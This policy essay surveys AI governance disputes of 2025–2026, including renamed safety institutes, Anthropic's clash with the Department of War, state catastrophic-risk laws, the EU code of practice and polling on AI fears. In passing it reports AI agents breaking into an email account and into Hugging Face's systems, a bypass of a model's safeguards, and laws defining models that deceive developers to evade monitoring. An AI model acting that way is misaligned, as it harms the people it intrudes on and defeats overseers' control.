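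*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order issued that July, turned the complaint about political views into policy. It accuses developers of sacrificing accuracy for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and another model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

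The 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" is milder than its title suggests. It covers only government purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems, and lets companies meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing the instructions and tests they use. It also allows a model to express partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can easily see them.

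The Viking pictures were a failure, because adjusting the model for fairness made it give false answers. But accuracy settles fewer cases than the order implies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user asks for 100 pictures of a chief executive in a country where 10 in 100 are women. A model trained mostly on old business magazines might show three women, an accurate one would show 10, and one adjusted for equal representation would show 50. A newspaper might want 10, and a school careers office might want 50. The developer has to choose a default, and historical records can't determine which one is right.

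The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of DEI, while condemning racial discrimination. A developer that finds its hiring model marking down Black applicants may wonder whether fixing this counts as preventing discrimination or promoting DEI. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI models was "really just unworkable". He expected AI companies to keep changing their models' output to suit whoever was in power.

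David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, directed his criticism at the companies. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (*Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, The Decoder).

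By August 2026 Sacks had left that role and had a better argument. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he objected to any new AI agency, comparing it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. He also thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". He was responding to an online post in which Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones.

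Exemptions deal with much of the complaint about start-ups, but they don't prevent queues. If an agency could test ten models a month and companies submitted twelve, 24 models would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait more than two months. An agency with enough staff wouldn't have this problem. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

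### What "security" leaves out

Lin and colleagues use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate attacks. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose to a patient is a safety problem, while a thief who tricks it into revealing her medical records is a security problem. The two goals can conflict. For example, a fire door has to open easily from inside so that people can escape, but this may also let a burglar's accomplice open it.

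"Security" can mean protection against attackers, but governments often use it to mean protecting the country against foreign enemies and serious crime. A hiring program that marks down women has no attacker and doesn't threaten the country, so it isn't a security problem in either sense. An AI takeover might have no human attacker either, but it would threaten the country. An institute whose remit changes from "safety" to "security" can therefore stop working on discrimination and continue working on catastrophe, which is roughly what happened in Britain.

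### Britain's new remit

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The institute's founding paper had included both safety and security in its scope. The table compares that paper with the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

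| Subject | Remit in 2023 | Remit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Part of "societal impacts", one of four testing priorities | The institute "will not focus on bias" |
| Freedom of speech | Not a listed priority | Also outside its focus |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Part of "societal impacts" | Not mentioned |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks | A testing priority | At the centre of the remit |
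| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed by name | A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | A testing priority | Missing from the announcement, but Kyle soon told Parliament it mattered |

Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, or with the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to losing control of AI completely. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. He may be right about how its scientists spent their time, in which case the government mainly abandoned a promise to study a wider range of risks, rather than existing work on them.

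Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes him as saying it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with the harms left out. He also pointed out that the International AI Safety Report had found concrete harm from biased systems, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

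Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Defenders of a narrow institute recommend this division of labour, but it works only if the other programmes can handle bias, and supporting new solutions is different from testing a frontier model for discrimination before millions of people use it.

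Loss of control remained a concern after the change from safety to security. Kyle warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute later ran the evaluation that Christiano described in Toronto, in which an agent broke into a programmer's email.

### America's new remit

The American institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps national security but doesn't mention individual rights, bias or loss of control. The centre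 was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which was an odd complaint because national security was the part of the old remit he kept.

He also gave the centre tasks that the British institute doesn't have. It would look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' AI and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Testing a company's models while promoting its interests abroad is an awkward combination. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s, partly because of that conflict. The centre's conflict is less serious because its agreements with companies are voluntary and it can't forbid anything.

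Supporters of AI safety disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie's view fits the work on weapons and hacking, which continued, but Carvao's fits the treatment of individual rights much better.

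### Anthropic and the Department of War

The next dispute was about whether a company could keep its own safety limits when its customer was the US military. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) on the condition that the department not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

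Amodei refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough". This is a safety argument in the engineering sense, though he didn't say how reliable a weapon would have to be. His objection to surveillance was about democracy. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*, but it wanted to make that decision itself.

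In March the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them:

- On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of one case. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label while it considered the matter, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports.
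- On 27 August Lin struck down the first label. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising them (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026).
- On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second label by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation.
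- On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. It was still going on in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The second law defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority saw no need for a bad motive, because in its view the law covers the company's actions, whatever its reasons. Anthropic denied having a remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use old versions forever. They worried that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

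On this reading, a developer's safeguard can be a security risk to its customer. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the label could in principle fit any of them if a secretary objected to the refusals and a court found the objection reasonable. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree or be designated.

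The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that no company should hold a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument against letting Amodei decide how the army fights, but a weaker one for declaring Anthropic a danger to national security. AFPI accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The department could have done so without applying the label, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars.

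### The Fable 5 directive

In June the government's complaint was almost the reverse. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking, and a more capable model, Mythos 5. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

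Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. This is the marginal risk argument that developers use for their own releases. Anthropic wrote that companies could hardly release any models if every one with such a weakness had to come off the market. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

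Nearly all these details come from Anthropic. The government hadn't published the directive (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so it may have had better reasons than the company knew. The Commerce Department ended the measure on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to some security commitments, and customers began to regain access the next day (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

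In March the government thought Anthropic's restrictions were too strong, and in June it thought they were too easy to get around. These positions are compatible, because a government can want a model that does whatever its own officials ask and gives foreigners no help with hacking. But the administration had promised not to hold back innovation, and its decision to take a commercial product off the market for 18 days without publishing its reasons is a good example of the central control that Sacks had warned about.

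Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government began to study how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security.

### "Control" in Britain and *anquan* in China

British ministers have since changed their vocabulary again. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he would put these principles ahead of a British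 AI law.

The term "control" returns attention to the AI systems themselves, which were also a main subject at Bletchley, after "security" had drawn it to criminals and foreign enemies. Discrimination, which Britain removed from its institute's remit in 2025, is not one of the compact's four headings.

The change from safety to security is harder to express in Chinese because the word *anquan* covers both. The British institute's old and new names can have the same literal translation. When Chinese officials promise *anquan* standards for AI, an English translator has to guess from context whether they mean preventing accidents, stopping attackers or protecting the state.

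Chinese official texts may well use "safety" to cover both political content and loss of control over AI. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists content that violates "core socialist values" as its first risk and discriminatory content as its second. Vance fears a government that treats unwelcome opinions as a safety problem in this way. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

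### What the right shares with civil rights groups

Conservatives and civil rights organisations both believe that whoever defines safety gains power over everyone else. Both have also complained that AI systems treat groups unequally. The order on "woke AI" cites a model that wouldn't celebrate white people's achievements, and Silva and Oduro object to filters that treat African American English as offensive. An evaluator could test for both faults by writing 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in the group they mention or the dialect they use, and counting how often the model refuses only one request in a pair.

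They disagree about cases that pass this test. Suppose a program rejects every applicant who has ever faced an eviction claim, and that, to use invented figures, 10% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants have faced one. The program treats people with the same record in the same way, but it rejects Black applicants two and a half times as often. Civil rights organisations would ask the landlord to justify that difference or change the program, and the Trump administration wants to abolish the legal rule that lets them do so.

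Defining safety gives little power to whoever defines it unless something depends on the definition. Britain's institute can't block a release, so its new remit mainly changed what its staff test. The Department of War, however, had a large budget and the backing of a 2018 law, so it could exclude Anthropic from its contractors' systems as well as its own.

Conservatives in office have mostly used that kind of power, though people who fear it might be expected to limit it, for example by requiring officials to publish their criteria and hear objections before they act. The order on "woke AI" makes federal contracts depend on a model's neutrality and names one ideology as its example of a dogma. A later president could keep the purchasing rule and name a different ideology.

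## Which harms the rules count as safety risks

Several governments now attach legal duties to their definitions of AI safety. Large developers must assess some dangers, publish plans for dealing with them and report some incidents. Critics say these rules leave out civil rights and labour, and they are right about the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The European Union's rules mention fundamental rights repeatedly, but developers have considerable freedom to decide that a particular threat to those rights doesn't need a full assessment.

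### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, came into force in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large models. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

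- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes more harms than the numbers do. The hypothetical hospital program described earlier, which killed 1,200 people a year by giving patients the wrong priority, would fall outside the definition because the deaths were separate incidents. It would still fall outside if all 1,200 people died on the same day, because giving patients the wrong priority is not on the list.

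Oddly, the wording also covers a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage if a model acts on its own, but probably not if a criminal gang supervises the model throughout. In the second case, humans oversaw the conduct, and the law counts help given to criminals only when it involves weapons of mass destruction. A lawyer could argue that a model the gang had tricked past its safeguards had evaded its developer's control, but that stretches the wording.

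New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing New York's bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, which California had already changed significantly at the request of AI developers. Legislators negotiated some stricter terms, but the definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definition in Illinois's SB 315 as "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

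California's legislators settled on the figure of 50 people after an earlier version of SB 53 had covered risks of more than 100 deaths, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Officials must now review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers every year, but they don't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The range of companies covered can therefore change as the technology does, while the harms covered stay as they were in 2025.

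None of the three definitions mentions discrimination, privacy or work. The Service Employees International Union nonetheless supported SB 53, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

### What developers must report

All three states also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be much smaller than a catastrophe. There are four kinds:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
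- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as passed by the legislature) also allows 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers in all three states must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

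The wording of these definitions leaves it unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. As far as anyone has reported, nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company, rather than merely gone unnoticed, and if this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about both conditions. A rule meant to give governments early warning of loss of control should cover the best-known case of it more clearly.

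### Fundamental rights in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats safety as one of several things to protect, alongside health and fundamental rights. Its definition of "systemic risk", which triggers extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, covers harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) also separates safety from rights, scoring AI policies on "safety & security" and on "civil & human rights". So a law can cover rights without calling them safety, and what it requires developers to do about those rights matters more than the label.

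A code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission sets out much of what the rules count as a safety risk. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

The code's treatment of rights changed during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. Even so, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* argued that "remote and speculative risks" were over-represented and that large developers had supplied the definitions. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so at least one kind of remote risk was more immediate than it had seemed.

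The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights to an optional list. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights organisation 5Rights told the Commission that this would turn the protection of rights into a business decision. They also objected that the draft made it optional to consider the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Outside assessors would not have corrected an omission, because they had to examine only the risks the developer had selected.

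The drafters' main legal argument was that a systemic risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and weaker programs also discriminate, so on this view discrimination usually isn't a systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow, because the number of people a model reaches also matters under the Act.

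The Act's wording supported the drafters, since it requires the risk to be specific to those capabilities. CDT's stronger reply cited research in which larger models were better at processing African American English than smaller ones but could show more prejudice against people who used it. If that pattern holds for the most advanced models, some discrimination gets worse as models improve, and the drafters' own test would be a reason to include it.

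The final code, published in July 2025, was a compromise. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also draw up a list of other possible risks. The examples they have to consider include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. They then keep only the risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale.

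Suppose a developer finds that its model ranks women below equally qualified men. The developer has to consider this, which is more than the third draft required. But it can point out that recruitment software did the same thing ten years ago, conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, and drop it from the assessment. It couldn't drop cyberattacks on the same grounds, even though people were hacking computers long before AI.

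### Company frameworks in public law

The compulsory risks resemble those in the safety frameworks that companies had already written, most of which leave out discrimination. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as the exceptions. The civil society letter reports only one exception among the nine frameworks that the code's drafters had cited, but its criterion was serious attention to child sexual abuse material as well as human rights.

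According to the letter, one argument for the third draft was that companies already using such frameworks could comply easily. This is fairly direct evidence that company documents influenced a public rule. That influence isn't necessarily a scandal, since regulators often start from what an industry already does, but it can't justify leaving out the harms that the industry left out.

The American laws depend on company frameworks even more. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic. California's legislators described such frameworks as an existing "industry best practice". They defined catastrophe themselves but let each developer decide how close to it a model may come. According to the committee analysis of the earlier version of SB 53, the bill "does not prescribe any particular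 standards" for the companies' plans.

New York's law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Suppose Company A promises not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by 10 percentage points, and Company B sets its limit at 50 points. If both release models that raise the chance by 30 points, Company A could have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation because it broke its promise, while Company B would owe nothing because it kept its promise.

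Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but they won't have to judge whether 50 points was a sensible limit. Publication at least lets outsiders compare the two limits and ask Company B to explain its choice.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments had a wider list of risks available. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey that many governments support, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

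When California's legislators explained the purpose of SB 53, they referred to "malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the report's three headings. They didn't mention the third, systemic risks, under which the report discusses jobs. The EU uses "systemic risk" differently. The four risks that it requires developers to assess would all fit under malicious use or malfunctions in the report, so a labour advocate shouldn't assume that these assessments cover unemployment.

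### Four cases

The table applies the rules to four invented cases. In each one, a large developer's frontier model is involved.

- A hiring tool rejects qualified Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones.
- A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, and he dies.
- A model carries out a cyberattack without human supervision and causes $2 billion in damage to property.
- A company lawfully replaces 10,000 employees with AI.

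The column on serious incidents refers to a separate reporting duty in the EU's AI Act.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU code of practice | EU "serious incident" | Typical company framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Not covered | Developer must consider discrimination but may rule it out | Yes, if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights | Not covered, except by NVIDIA and Cohere |
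| Chatbot and self-harm | Probably not covered | Developer must consider public mental health but may rule it out | Probably, because somebody died | Not covered |
| AI-run cyberattack | Covered | Compulsory to assess | Yes | Covered |
| Mass layoff | Not covered | Developer must consider economic security but may rule it out | No | Not covered |

The cyberattack is the only case that every rule covers. The rules cover the layoff least. It might cost the workers more than $1 billion in wages, but lost wages aren't normally damage to property, and replacing employees isn't one of the three kinds of conduct in the American definition.

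The chatbot case is the least certain in the American column. One death counts as a critical safety incident if it results from "loss of control", which the three laws don't define. The dead man's family could argue that the developer had lost control of what its chatbot told people. A court would more likely reserve the term for a model that resists or escapes direction, and this one was only answering its user. Sixty such deaths in a year wouldn't count as a catastrophe either, because each would be a separate incident.

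The serious incident column shows that Europe's reporting rule is much broader than its list of compulsory assessments. A single death or a breach of discrimination law can count as a serious incident. A developer may therefore have to report a harm that it did not have to assess before release. However, the rule depends on the developer finding out about the harm.

### Whether other laws cover the rest

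Lawmakers can reply that an AI safety law doesn't have to cover every harm. New York's RAISE Act explicitly adds its duties to those under other laws and doesn't limit anyone's existing rights. Civil rights law would still apply to a biased hiring tool.

This reply works quite well in some places. Illinois left discrimination out of its AI safety law, but since January 2026 its human rights law has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's law on companion chatbots took effect the same month. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. New York has required a similar procedure since November 2025. Such a law is far more useful to the family in the second case than one with a threshold of 50 casualties.

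Some legislators would rather include such harms in the safety rules themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* would define a "child safety incident" as one involving the death or injury of a minor, and would allow the public to report incidents at large chatbot companies as well as at frontier developers.

Employment law protects the 10,000 workers less. Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and European employers have to consult workers' representatives. These duties give workers time to prepare, but they don't require anyone to assess a new model's effect on employment before its release.

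A more general weakness of the reply is timing. A frontier developer has to assess catastrophic risks before anyone is hurt, whereas a rejected applicant usually has to discover the discrimination, find a lawyer and prove the claim afterwards. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but few other places require anything similar. This difference in timing is easier to defend for irreparable harms than for a cyberattack that costs $1 billion.

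The experts drafting the EU code gave the same reply when they moved fundamental rights to the optional list. They pointed to the AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI and to the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and dominant technology companies. CDT reviewed each of these. The platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law on dominant companies does not require them to assess risks to rights. Data protection law applies only to some models, and regulators decide case by case.

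The AI Act's rules on particular uses are the most relevant to the hiring tool because they class recruitment software as high-risk. The tool's maker must manage risks to fundamental rights, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties until as late as December 2027. CDT objects that the maker must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from an underlying general-purpose model, the maker may be unable to remove it. The third draft also let model developers keep their bias checks private.

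A recruitment firm can find the bias without the developer's records by testing the tool with paired applications. But it would then have to change models or persuade the developer to fix this one, and a small firm has little influence over a company like OpenAI or Google. Developers could partly address this problem with little effort by sharing the results of their bias checks with business customers.

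### Federal moves against state laws

In the United States, the other laws also face federal opposition. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an order meant to override state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them.

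The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it claimed might force models to give false answers. It also called for a national law that would override conflicting state rules, except those that protect children. A state rule about chatbots and teenagers would therefore be less likely to be overridden than one about biased hiring. People who rely on state civil rights law to cover harms that AI safety laws omit have good reason to worry.

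The draft Great American AI Act would divide the subject differently, overriding state rules on developing models but not rules on using them. The three state laws on catastrophic risk would be the most likely to be overridden, because they regulate developers. Illinois could probably still punish an employer for using a biased tool. The chatbot laws are harder to classify, because a procedure for responding to suicidal users may involve both how a company trains a model and how it runs the service.

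The three states have prepared for federal rules on catastrophic risk. Each provides a way for developers to meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Congress could copy this approach and add a clause like New York's that preserves other laws. Developers would then have one national standard for catastrophic risk, and states could keep protecting job applicants and chatbot users.

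## Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms

The new state laws on frontier AI give developers detailed duties about catastrophes and none about discrimination. Many people who work on present harms attribute this to talk of extinction, which they think draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

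An essay in Noema the same year warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from present harms. One group could be distracted without the others, so each needs its own evidence. There is fairly good evidence about the public, some about researchers and very little about governments.

### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about catastrophe draws the public's attention from present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

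Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the stories would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, or how significant its impact would be.

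The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The number in brackets is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a result as significant if this number is below 0.05.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.25 (0.01) |
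| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37), Study 2 | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051), Study 2 | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the third study, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

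The last row is the main reason for caution. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study found no such fall, and its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 of a point, so a fall of more than 0.2 is unlikely. However, participants rated one statement of each kind in the second study and all of them in the third. Contrast may also explain the fall in the second study, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity might give a biased hiring program a 6 instead of a 7 without caring any less about it.

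Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because a participant can give every danger a high rating, while a voter with one vote or a donor with limited money has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the effect sizes in their article are for the ratings.

The control group is another problem, because comparing it with the first group only shows how reading about extinction differs from reading nothing. It doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about present harms. An editor with room for one AI story has to choose between extinction and wrongful arrests, and readers who never see the story about arrests can't worry about them. Five headlines also can't show what years of such coverage would do.

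In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments independently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, counts them as evidence that concern about catastrophe doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open the questions about funding and regulators.

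### Polls since September 2026

Americans saw far more than five headlines about catastrophe in September 2026. Pachocki and Amodei published their warnings that month, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. If such warnings crowd out other worries, polls taken afterwards might show some sign of it.

Polling shows no obvious trade-off between concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. That question doesn't cleanly separate present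 from future dangers, because harm by humans includes a terrorist using AI to make a virus.

In an AP-NORC poll from early October, about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Later that month, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) described a Chapman University survey in which people feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than they feared climate change.

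Older polls mostly show concern about extinction and concern about AI's other effects rising together. YouGov found in 2025 that more Americans were concerned about extinction than in March of that year, and that slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI, though fewer expected it to cut jobs in their own industry. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs overall rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

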